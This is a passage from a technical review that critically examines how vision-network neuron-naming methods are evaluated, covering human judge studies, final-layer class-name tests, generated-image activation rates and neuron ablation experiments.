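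## Evidence from human judges

A selection rule returns neurons and names whether or not the names fit, so the evidence for them has to come from outside the method. Kalibhat and colleagues ran three studies of FALCON's words on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Rating FALCON's words

In the first study, judges saw a neuron's six highest-scoring words and two groups of images. Group A held cropped images that highly activated the neuron, and Group B held lowly activating images. The judges marked the words that did not describe what set Group A apart. Kalibhat and colleagues collected three people's answers on each of 600 words. They counted a word as unrelated if at least 65% of the judges (at least two of the three) marked it, and as related otherwise.

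They then scored FALCON as if it had predicted that only the first K words were related. Precision is the share of the first K words that count as related. Recall is the share of all related words that appear among the first K. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 558 words (six for each of 93 neurons) rather than 600, with 470 of them related.

The paper does not include a useful comparison with the same six words in random order. On average, the first K positions would hold K/6 of the 470 related words, so recall would be K/6 and precision would be 470/558, or 84.23%, at every K.

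| K | Related words in the first K | Precision | Precision, random order | Recall | Recall, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 of 93 | 94.62% | 84.23% | 18.72% | 16.67% |
| 2 | 172 of 186 | 92.47% | 84.23% | 36.60% | 33.33% |
| 3 | 248 of 279 | 88.89% | 84.23% | 52.77% | 50.00% |
| 4 | 323 of 372 | 86.82% | 84.23% | 68.72% | 66.67% |
| 5 | 398 of 465 | 85.60% | 84.23% | 84.68% | 83.33% |
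| 6 | 470 of 558 | 84.23% | 84.23% | 100% | 100% |

In their introduction, Kalibhat and colleagues report a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84 for K = 5. A random order would score 0.84 and 0.83. FALCON's ranking places about six more related words in the first five positions than chance would, out of 465, so the reported figures are almost entirely due to the high share of related words.

The ranking does better at K = 1. The top word was related for 88 of the 93 neurons, where a random order would average 78, with a standard deviation of at most 3.5. Recall is 18.72%, close to the maximum of 19.8% that 93 words out of 470 allow. From first to sixth position, the numbers of related words are 88, 84, 76, 75, 75 and 72, so the ranking mostly helps in the first two places. Kalibhat and colleagues take the rise in recall from the fourth word onwards as a sign that people accept the first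 four or five words. But recall rises by about 17 percentage points with each added word in any order, and here the largest gain comes from the first.

#### What 84% is worth

The high base rate is stronger evidence for FALCON than the ranking is, since it suggests that most of the words FALCON shows are at least acceptable. The strength of that evidence depends on the labelling rule, which counts a word as related unless at least two judges mark it as unrelated. If the judges had ignored the images and each marked a random quarter of the words as unrelated, 84.4% of the words would still have counted as related.

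The judges probably did better than random marking. Kalibhat and colleagues report an average agreement of 79%, which the main text describes as the overlap between the judges' selections. If this means that two judges gave the same answer on 79% of words, random marking can't explain both that figure and the 84.23% of words found related, because judges who marked a quarter of the words at random would agree on only 62.5%. The appendix instead defines agreement as the share of judges who find a word relevant. On that reading, random marking would make 88.6% of the words related and perfect agreement would make it 79%, so the actual 84.23% is about halfway between. The preference for FALCON's first word also shows that the answers weren't random.

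Words that every judge accepted had an average CLIP score of 0.284, compared with 0.067 for words that every judge rejected. If these are Word Scores, the average for rejected words is below FALCON's cut-off of 0.08, and enforcing the cut-off would have raised the base rate.

The most useful addition to the study would be a set of wrong words for comparison. If some judges had seen the komondor neuron's images with six words from the ambulance neuron, the share they accepted would have given a baseline for the 84%. Kalibhat and colleagues included no control questions, though they used a few tasks with poor word sets to check that workers were reliable.

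### FALCON against other methods

The second study covered 115 neurons. Judges saw the same two groups of images and chose which of three explanations best described Group A but not Group B. They chose FALCON's 86.40% of the time, MILAN's 13.47% and Network Dissection's 0.12%.

Such a wide margin is unlikely to be due to chance, but the question favoured FALCON. Its contrastive step removes words that fit the lowly activating images, and the judges' instructions penalised those same words. MILAN and Network Dissection don't use these images. If MILAN described the komondor neuron as "white dogs", the description would fit every picture in Group A but still lose, because Group B also shows white dogs. FALCON also gives several words, while Network Dissection gives only one, chosen from a list with few animal breeds. The judges had to choose one of three explanations, so the result can show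 which was best but not whether any of them was good.

The third study replaced CLIP's search through LAION for captions with BLIP-2, a model that writes captions for images, and left the rest of FALCON unchanged. Over 91 neurons, judges preferred the version with CLIP and LAION 58.12% of the time and the BLIP-2 version 41.8%. This margin is 16 points, compared with 73 over MILAN, so the source of the captions seems to matter much less than what the two versions share, such as the contrastive step and the list of several words.

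Even the 16-point margin is uncertain, because Kalibhat and colleagues don't report the number of judges. Its standard error would be about 6 points with three judges per neuron and about 10 with one, in which case the preference would be within the range expected by chance.

### What the judges did not see

All three studies tested only neurons that FALCON had selected for naming, so they can't show how well it describes a typical neuron. Every image in Group A activated the neuron above FALCON's threshold, and every image in Group B activated it below its mean, so the judges saw nothing in between. If a komondor neuron also responded moderately to mops and sheep, the images might not have shown it.

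According to Oikarinen and colleagues, a judge who sees only a neuron's highly activating images can estimate P(concept | neuron is active), which they call recall. The estimate is the share of those images that fit the description. This recall is measured over images and is unrelated to the recall over words in FALCON's table. Their example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

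| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision here is P(neuron is active | concept). A judge who sees only the two dogs and the cat has no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal", because both fit every picture. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo let the judge choose between the two, because they are animals but not pets.

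FALCON's Group B partly fills this gap. If it contained the bear, a judge could reject "animal". But FALCON chooses Group B images whose activations on all the other neurons resemble those of the highly activating images, and the flamingo might not qualify. The contrastive step also removes any word it finds in Group B, so the group contains images that fit FALCON's final words but fail to activate the neuron only if that step missed them. The comparison can therefore catch some descriptions that are too broad, but it doesn't show how many komondors fail to activate the neuron.

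### Judging images across the whole range

In *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), raters see a description and 15 images, and select the images that contain what it describes. The neuron's activations come in afterwards, when the researchers compute how well they correlate with the raters' answers:

ρ = average over images i of (a(i) − mean(a)) · (c(i) − mean(c)) / (std(a) · std(c))

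Here a(i) is the activation on image i, and c(i) is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The correlation falls if a description is too broad or too narrow. If we add a photograph of a car to the six animals and treat the pets neuron as either on or off, the correlation is 1 for "pet", 0.73 for "dog" and 0.35 for "animal".

Cost makes it hard to have people rate every image. At $0.004 per rating, three ratings for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images cost $600 for a single description. A small random sample is not enough, because most concepts are rare and the sample might not contain any examples.

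Oikarinen and colleagues instead sample the images that should affect the correlation most. They use SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to estimate which images contain the concept. They draw 80% of the sample in proportion to the size of each image's expected term in the correlation formula, and 20% at random. They then weight each image by its probability under random sampling divided by its probability under their method, so that favouring some images doesn't bias the estimate.

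Careless ratings are a second problem. In a test, the workers were wrong about 23% of the time. For a concept in 50 of the 50,000 images, a single worker with that error rate would correctly select about 38 images and wrongly select about 11,500. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule to combine each image's ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 5%, two votes out of three raise the probability only to 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. Three votes raise it to 66%. The prior can be the same for all images, or it can be an estimate from SigLIP for each one.

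#### Which methods came out on top

The study took 100 random neurons from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet labels. Five methods described each neuron, producing 1,000 descriptions in total. Three people rated 180 images for each description, at a total cost of $2,160.

Two of the methods, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, come from Oikarinen and Weng. In this study, Linear Explanations could use only one concept per neuron instead of a weighted sum. INVERT picks the class label that best separates a neuron's high activations from its low ones. Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, has language models write a description from the top images. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test its ideas. These are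 the average correlations:

| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

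Linear Explanations ranks first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. They think the methods based on language models did worse because those methods focus on the top images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron.

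The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends heavily on SigLIP. The tested version learns its concepts from SigLIP's labels, so a prior from SigLIP is likely to favour it. With a uniform prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant in either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43), although it still beats the other three methods significantly. Using correlation as the measure also suits a method that fits all activations, much as the question in FALCON's second study suited FALCON. The makers of two of the methods ran the study, which is another reason for caution, though Describe-and-Dissect comes from the same group and did poorly.

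It is also unclear how much the human ratings add to SigLIP. In a test on ResNet-50 neurons with clear class labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description with a uniform prior, which is more than the 540 collected in the main study. SigLIP may do less well on textures or unusual concepts, where human judgement would be more useful. Agreement among the workers was also fairly low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 descriptions and 0.19 for the transformer descriptions. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 on the test neurons, so the low agreement is partly due to the workers rather than the task.

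The low correlations are harder to explain away. Even at the best average, 0.245, the description accounts for only about 6% of the variation in activation. Noisy ratings lower the figure, and a yes-or-no concept can't match a graded activation exactly. But some neurons in the transformer scored above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, so a good description can score well. No ResNet-50 neuron scored very high. One responds to both trains and invertebrates, and no single phrase could describe it well.

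Oikarinen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on finding neurons for a given concept. For each class in three datasets that the ResNet-50 had not seen in training, they took the neuron whose description was most similar to the class name and measured how well its activation separated that class from the others. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average AUROC was 0.787 for Linear Explanations, 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, a set of scenes, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect scored almost the same, at 0.727 and 0.726. Descriptions that fit the whole range of activations thus seem somewhat better for looking up a concept, but the differences are small.

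#### FALCON's absence

Oikarinen and colleagues did not include FALCON among the five methods that people judged, or among the candidates they first compared using SigLIP alone. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with fewer ratings, mentions FALCON as a CLIP-based method but doesn't test it either. So few neurons in a supervised ResNet-50 pass FALCON's usual threshold that a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one of them on average.

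The SigLIP comparison included the two methods that FALCON had beaten, Network Dissection and MILAN. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection had an average correlation of 0.124 and MILAN 0.092, compared with 0.241 for Linear Explanations and 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect. On the transformer, Network Dissection and MILAN both fell below 0.04. FALCON's judges had strongly preferred MILAN to Network Dissection, but here Network Dissection scored higher on both networks. The results don't contradict each other, because the neurons and the measure differ. However, the two methods FALCON beat do badly on later layers of ImageNet networks, and no human study has compared FALCON with CLIP-Dissect or Linear Explanations.

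## Evidence from known class names and generated images

Researchers can also check a neuron's proposed name without human judges. They can test the naming method on neurons whose correct names they already know, or generate images from the proposed name and see whether the neuron responds to them.

### Final-layer neurons as an answer key

Each final-layer neuron holds the score for one class, so its correct name is the name of that class. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect by running it on the final layer without giving it the class names, then comparing the names it produced with the correct ones. Ahn and colleagues ran the same test on five methods, using all 1,000 final-layer neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

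The hit rate measures how often a method's answer exactly matches the class name. It counts a close answer, such as "fish" for "tench", as wrong, so two other scores measure similarity in meaning. Both are the cosine similarity between vectors for the answer and the class name. One uses vectors from CLIP's text encoder, and the other uses vectors from MPNet, a language model trained only on text.

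| Method | Concept set | CLIP similarity | MPNet similarity | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden labels (1,200) | 0.7229 | 0.2989 | 0.001 |
| MILAN | none (free text) | 0.7300 | 0.2485 | 0.001 |
| FALCON | LAION-400m captions | 0.7065 | 0.1790 | 0.001 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet class names (1,000) | 0.9340 | 0.8376 | 0.933 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden labels (1,200) | 0.7369 | 0.3432 | 0.108 |
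| CLIP-Dissect | WordNet nouns (80,000) | 0.8689 | 0.6846 | 0.456 |
| WWW | ImageNet class names (1,000) | 0.9325 | 0.8327 | 0.955 |
| WWW | Broden labels (1,200) | 0.7758 | 0.4414 | 0.091 |
| WWW | WordNet nouns (80,000) | 0.8858 | 0.6945 | 0.645 |

Wrong names still score well above zero on CLIP similarity. Network Dissection, MILAN and FALCON almost never find the class name, yet all score above 0.70. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.7 to 1, which makes the gap between FALCON's 0.7065 and WWW's 0.8858 larger than it looks.

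With WordNet nouns, WWW finds the exact class name far more often than CLIP-Dissect. This may be partly because WWW can keep several words for a neuron, while CLIP-Dissect gives only one. WWW has a smaller lead in F1 score, which penalises extra words (0.420 to 0.365). It also scores higher on the two similarity measures, but only by 0.01 to 0.02.

FALCON has the lowest similarity scores of the five methods, although Ahn and colleagues had to alter it for the test. They changed its threshold to 0.35 because the official one left some final-layer neurons without a name, and they named single neurons instead of groups. Even so, a hit rate of 0.001 is surprisingly low. FALCON's vocabulary clearly includes some of the right answers, since it found the ImageNet classes "komondor", "ambulance" and "pineapple" for penultimate neurons in self-supervised networks. The result may depend on what counted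 as FALCON's answer, because a full caption, for example, could never exactly match a class name.

### How much the concept set decides

Broden's labels lack most of ImageNet's class names, so every method must get most of the neurons wrong with this concept set. The network, neurons and matching procedure stay the same, but CLIP-Dissect's hit rate falls from 0.933 with the class names to 0.108 with Broden, and WWW's falls from 0.955 to 0.091.

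In the same rows, the choice of label list clearly affects CLIP similarity far more than the choice of method. With Broden's labels, CLIP-Dissect scores 0.014 higher than Network Dissection. Giving CLIP-Dissect the class names instead adds another 0.197, about 14 times as much. The comparison is rough because Network Dissection also used Broden's images, so the first difference isn't due only to the method.

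A longer list of candidate labels doesn't necessarily help. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so the list of WordNet nouns should contain nearly all the right answers, but it also contains about 79,000 wrong ones. With the WordNet list, CLIP-Dissect's hit rate is less than half of what it is with the class names alone. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 scenes, Broden's 1,200 labels worked better than WordNet's 80,000 nouns, probably because Broden includes many scenes. WWW's MPNet similarity was 0.64 with Broden and 0.50 with WordNet.

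Results also vary between papers that use the same concept set. Ahn and colleagues found WWW ahead of CLIP-Dissect with Broden's labels on ResNet-50, by 0.776 to 0.737 in CLIP similarity. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reports the opposite order for the same network and labels, with CLIP-Dissect at 0.794 and WWW at 0.779. A lead of a few hundredths is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

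### Activation ranking nearly solves the test

In the version of the test where the only possible answers are the 1,000 class names, a method needs no image-text model. Shi and colleagues included Act-Values, which ranks by mean activation and here names each neuron after the class whose images activate it most on average. It correctly named 99.4% of the final-layer neurons in both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95.6% and 95.0%, and MICLIP 100%.

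The result for Act-Values is expected, because training raises the "zebra" neuron's activation on zebra images above those of the other final-layer neurons, so zebra images will nearly always have the highest average for it. The rule has the advantage of labelled images, which CLIP-Dissect doesn't need. But since such a simple rule misses only six neurons in 1,000, a high score on this version is only weak evidence that a method can interpret a neuron whose role is unknown. CLIP-Dissect's additional errors probably come from how CLIP matches words to pictures, since the activations identify the class almost perfectly.

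MICLIP's perfect score is also less impressive than it seems. MICLIP learns from pairs of activations and predicted labels, and the predicted label is the name of the most active final-layer neuron. When MICLIP is applied to the final layer, its training data therefore already link neurons to their names. The penultimate layer has no such link.

The test is harder with general word lists. Shi and colleagues also used the 3,000, 10,000 and 20,000 most common English words, and MICLIP beat CLIP-Dissect with all three lists. On ResNet-50 with the longest list, the CLIP similarity was 0.815 for MICLIP and 0.790 for CLIP-Dissect. Switching from the shortest list to the longest raised CLIP-Dissect's score by more than that difference, from 0.746 to 0.790.

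The final-layer test is most useful for exposing failures. If a method can't recognise a zebra neuron in the final layer, where the highly activating images mostly show zebras, there is little reason to trust the names it gives neurons in other layers. Success is weaker evidence, because a penultimate-layer neuron may respond to a texture, part of an object or several unrelated things, none of which are among the class names used in the test.

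### SIEVE's activation rate

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* extends testing to the penultimate layer by asking whether a name can produce images that activate the neuron. SIEVE's verification step works as follows:

1. Give the proposed name to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and make a set of pictures.
2. Find the activation that the neuron exceeds on only 1% of the probe images.
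3. Run the generated pictures through the network and count the share that exceed this level.

This share is the activation rate. A photograph drawn at random from the probe dataset has a 1% chance of exceeding the level. For neuron 162 of a ResNet-18, the names "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both came from the neuron's highly activating images. Generated pictures of the first had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the second, which helped to distinguish between the names.

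The next table gives results for ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect, WWW and SIEVE all chose from the same 3,000 common words.

| Method | CLIP similarity, final layer | Mean activation rate, penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.7073 | 45.01% |
| MILAN | 0.7192 | 46.10% |
| FALCON | 0.7031 | 46.32% |
| WWW | 0.7713 | 50.23% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7595 | 51.46% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.7868 | 57.91% |
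| SIEVE | 0.7914 | 86.29% |
| SIEVE without verification | 0.7656 | 72.87% |
| SIEVE without filter, clusters or verification | 0.6738 | 45.57% |

SIEVE's activation rate is about 1.5 times CLIP-Dissect's, but it excludes the names SIEVE proposed that did worst on this same measure. The procedure computes the mean activation rate, discards every name below that mean, and averages the rates of the remaining names to get SIEVE's final score.

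This step raises the average activation rate whether or not the names are good. For example, if four names have rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, their mean is 0.6. Removing the last two, which are below it, raises the mean to 0.85, but the remaining names are no better than before. If the same pictures are used for both the filtering and the final score, as the description suggests, names that passed by luck also keep their inflated rates. Scoring the remaining names on a second set of pictures would correct for this, much as Sen Sarma and colleagues kept a fifth of their retrieved images for a second check.

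The version of SIEVE without verification gives a fairer comparison, and it beats CLIP-Dissect by 15 percentage points rather than 28. Part of that lead may come from easier neurons rather than better names. SIEVE first drops neurons whose highest activations don't stand out from their usual level, and these are probably the hardest to name. Its average therefore covers only the neurons that pass this filter, and its final score covers only those that also have at least one name left after verification. The paper doesn't state whether the other methods' averages cover the same neurons. Scoring CLIP-Dissect on only the neurons that SIEVE kept would show how much of the lead comes from this selection.

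Verification also raised SIEVE's final-layer CLIP similarity from 0.766 to 0.791, even though the generated pictures contain no information about which class name is correct. The names it removed were therefore probably worse on average. Removing doubtful names is sensible for someone who wants a short list of reliable ones. It is a problem only when the short list's score is compared with other methods' scores for everything they named.

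Where the correct names are known, SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect score almost the same, 0.791 and 0.787. The large gap between them appears only on the measure SIEVE uses to choose its names.

### CoSy's comparison with ordinary photographs

*CoSy* (Concept Synthesis) had already used generated images to compare naming methods in 2024. It makes 50 pictures of each proposed name with Stable Diffusion XL, usually from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the name. The control images are ordinary photographs from the validation set of the dataset the network was trained on, such as ImageNet. They cover all the classes, so they represent a broad mixture of other things.

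One of *CoSy*'s scores, the AUC, is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the average activation for generated pictures minus the average for control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If a name is unrelated to the neuron, the AUC should be about 0.5 and the MAD about 0.

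A high AUC is easier to reach than a high SIEVE activation rate. If every generated picture activates a neuron more strongly than 95% of the control photographs do, but less strongly than the other 5%, the AUC is 0.95 and the activation rate is 0, because none of the pictures reaches the top 1%.

Because the test compares generated pictures with real photographs, a neuron might score highly by responding to the look of generated images. In a check on final-layer neurons in four networks, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen names had averages from 0.44 to 0.49, so being a generated picture was not enough to raise the score. Neurons in earlier layers could still respond to features that the prompts encourage, such as close-ups or blurred backgrounds.

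In the same check, generated pictures of a class activated its neuron slightly more than real photographs did. Sen Sarma and colleagues found the opposite in most of their pairs of real and generated scenes. The results may differ because a close-up of one object is easier to generate clearly than a room containing several specified objects.

#### How the methods scored

*CoSy* tested 50 random penultimate neurons in each network. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, repeated the benchmark with 100 neurons per network when they introduced a new naming method, which is unrelated to the image-detection method LINe. These are the average AUCs from both studies:

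| Network and training data | MILAN, *CoSy* | CLIP-Dissect, *CoSy* | INVERT, *CoSy* | CLIP-Dissect, Zaigrajew and colleagues | INVERT, Zaigrajew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

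CLIP-Dissect and INVERT score well above chance in both studies. INVERT has an advantage on this measure because it chooses names by maximising an AUC on labelled photographs. Both methods score lower in the second study, by as much as 0.10 for INVERT. The choice of random neurons alone can't explain a drop that large, so scores from different runs of the benchmark are not directly comparable.

FALCON did badly in *CoSy*, which could apply it only to the second, third and fourth layer blocks of ResNet-18. Its AUC there was around 0.5, about what a random name would get. This test left out FALCON's selection rule. A supplementary test restored the original thresholds and compared the methods only on the 27 neurons that passed. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT still had higher MAD scores than FALCON, so the missing selection rule can't fully explain its poor result.

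FALCON's score may have suffered because its answer is a list of words. *CoSy* describes FALCON as returning only the highest-scoring concept, but the words often identify something only in combination. For the komondor neuron, the highest-scoring word after the contrastive step is "shaggy". An image generator given only that word could produce a carpet or a pony, and the neuron might not respond to either, even though the full list (shaggy, coat, komondor, corded) is accurate.

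Zaigrajew and colleagues blame cropping for the low scores of both FALCON and Describe-and-Dissect, because a crop can remove the context needed to recognise what it shows. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because SIEVE also names neurons from crops and, even without verification, has a higher activation rate than CLIP-Dissect, which uses whole images.

MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator. MILAN's descriptions include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a representative set of pictures. A low AUC can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generator failed to depict it. *CoSy* treats such failures as partly a fault of the description, because people should be able to understand an explanation, but "white areas" is understandable and could be correct for some neurons.

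#### A conflict over MILAN

The results for MILAN on ResNet-50's penultimate layer are hard to reconcile. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* reports an activation rate of 46.10%, while *CoSy* reports an AUC of 0.44. Every picture that counts towards the activation rate activates the neuron more than 99% of the photographs do. Even if all the other pictures activated it less than every photograph, the AUC would be about 0.46 (0.461 × 0.99). If the others activated it as much as a typical photograph does, the AUC would be about 0.73.

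Both papers use ImageNet's validation photographs for comparison. They may have used different prompts, neurons or versions of MILAN, and the activation rate would also be too high if it left out MILAN's weakest names. It is also unclear why Network Dissection, MILAN, FALCON and the stripped-down SIEVE all have rates between 45% and 47% when they choose names in very different ways. Measuring the activation rate of random names would show whether these methods do better than chance.

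### From generated pictures back to photographs

Pictures generated from a name are a good way to test whether what it describes is enough to activate a neuron. They can also show combinations that the probe dataset lacks. For example, pictures of brown dogs with corded coats can test whether the komondor neuron activates only when the coat is white.

The same pictures can't show what else activates the neuron. The activation rate is a form of precision, so it favours names that are too narrow, such as "dog" for the pets neuron that Oikarinen and colleagues describe. The name "mushroom" could get a perfect rate for a neuron that also responds to water towers. *CoSy*'s control photographs help only a little, because too small a share of them show water towers to lower the AUC much.

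LINE shows how far results on generated images and ordinary photographs can diverge. A language model proposes a name for a neuron, and Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of it. The name's score is the neuron's average activation on those images. The language model uses the scores to propose another name, and the process runs for ten rounds. On ResNet-50, the highest-scoring names had an AUC of 0.97 in *CoSy*'s test. Zaigrajew and colleagues also measured how well the names matched activations across ordinary photographs, using SigLIP to determine which images fit each name. There, the average correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.03 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.07 for Describe-and-Dissect.

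Correlations were also low with human raters, so the gap alone may overstate the problem, but the methods also rank differently on the two measures. Averaged over all six networks in the study, Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC of the four methods but the second-highest correlation. A method's score on generated images is therefore a poor basis for choosing it if the user wants a name that covers a neuron's behaviour on real images.

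LINE also has an advantage in *CoSy*'s test because both use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE with a different generator, FLUX.1, its AUC fell but stayed above the other methods' AUCs. On the ordinary photographs, the two versions of LINE did about equally well. This suggests that some of the original AUC came from names suited to one generator's images.

Generators also add their own context. A picture made from the word "snowplough" will probably contain snow, and a snow neuron would respond to it. To separate objects from their surroundings, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the named object from photographs while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neuron with that name almost to zero, which is better evidence for the name than a response to a whole generated scene.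 However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible flaws, so a failed test may be due to a bad edit rather than a wrong name.

All of these tests become less reliable when the network handles images unlike those the generator was trained on. SIEVE's activation rate was 84% for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 but 75% for one trained on satellite photographs, and CLIP-Dissect's rates were 57% and 43%. The generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views. Medical scans could pose the same problem.

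None of these tests involves the class weights, so even a name that passes them all doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for a class.

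## Evidence from switching neurons off and turning them up

If a network uses certain neurons to recognise a class, switching them off should lower its accuracy on that class, and turning them up should raise it. Both tests run the whole network with altered activations, so their results reflect the class weights. A fall in accuracy is informative only if switching off the same number of random neurons lowers it much less. Accuracy on other classes should stay about the same, or the neurons may be ones the network uses for every class.

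### Removing a class's neurons

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou tested their Shapley ranking by removing filters from Inception-v3. They ranked the filters for "carousel" on 25 images and measured accuracy on 25 others. Accuracy was 20% after they removed the top 10 filters and 8% after they removed the top 20. When they chose filters by neuron conductance, which extends integrated gradients to neurons inside the network, accuracy was 64% and 40%. With 20 filters removed, the network classified two images correctly under the Shapley ranking and ten under neuron conductance, a large difference but for only one class.

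Removing the top 40 filters for zebra, police van and dumbbell also sharply reduced accuracy on each class while overall accuracy held up. Overall accuracy was likely to hold up because the selection rule excludes the fifth of filters that contribute most to it. The overall figure can also hide large losses in a few other classes. If ten related classes each lost 50 points, the average over 1,000 classes would fall by only half a point.

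Ghorbani and Zou used their random control to test the accuracy of the whole network. Accuracy fell from 74% to 8% when they removed the 20 filters with the highest values for overall accuracy, but did not change when they removed 20 random filters. This is a weak control, because the network broke down only after losing about a tenth of its 17,216 filters at random.

Neurons can also lower accuracy on a group of images, so that removing them raises it. In a network that classifies faces by gender, Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a demographically balanced test set. Accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% on black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% on the whole set. Ranking filters by the absolute size of their effect would have mixed these filters with the helpful ones.

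In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed neurons one at a time from an AlexNet trained on scenes, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the average class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random neurons made a negligible difference. The paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose the neurons, so these drops may be somewhat exaggerated.

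Bau and colleagues avoided that problem by ranking neurons on training images and testing on validation images. They used the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that was also trained on scenes. They measured how accurately the network distinguished ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Neurons removed | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
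|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty neurons are therefore nearly necessary and nearly sufficient for this two-way test. Results for the other classes are similar: on average, removing a class's top 20 left its accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points. The top 20 for ski resorts aren't exclusive to that class, however. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points, and one class in 365 can account for at most 0.27, so other classes must have lost accuracy too.

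### Does a neuron's concept predict which class needs it?

Zhou and colleagues found a neuron that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on the "youth hostel" class and by 15 on "bedroom". Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points.

If one searches 365 classes for the one damaged most, some class will always look badly damaged. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and removed one rotated coordinate at a time. Removing a neuron generally did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing one of these random directions did.

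They also trained a simple classifier to predict which class a neuron's removal would harm most. Its only input was how well the neuron's active regions matched each of 1,198 labelled concepts. On networks it had not seen, it picked the right class out of 365 for 38.67% of neurons. What a neuron responds to is therefore useful evidence of which class its removal would harm most, although the prediction was wrong for most neurons.

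Neurons that are easy to name also tend to matter for several classes. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons most important to many classes matched concepts better than those important to one class or none. A user looking for neurons that matter only for the zebra class may therefore find ones that are harder to name.

Class-selective neurons can look unimportant if researchers measure only overall accuracy. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, scored each neuron in a ResNet-50 by

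selectivity = (highest class mean − mean on the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean on the other classes)

A neuron's selectivity is the difference in its activation between a class and the rest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Removing the most selective neurons hurt overall accuracy less than removing random ones in the early and middle stages, but more in the last stage. Zhou and colleagues' results help to explain the finding in the early stages, since removing a neuron that matters to only a few classes can do little harm to overall accuracy.

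Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the network's early and middle stages during training. The penalty impaired learning if it applied from the start but made little difference if it began after five passes through the data. They conclude that selective neurons in those stages are mostly left over from early training. Choosing neurons by selective activation is therefore riskier in those stages than near the output.

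### Five neurons per class

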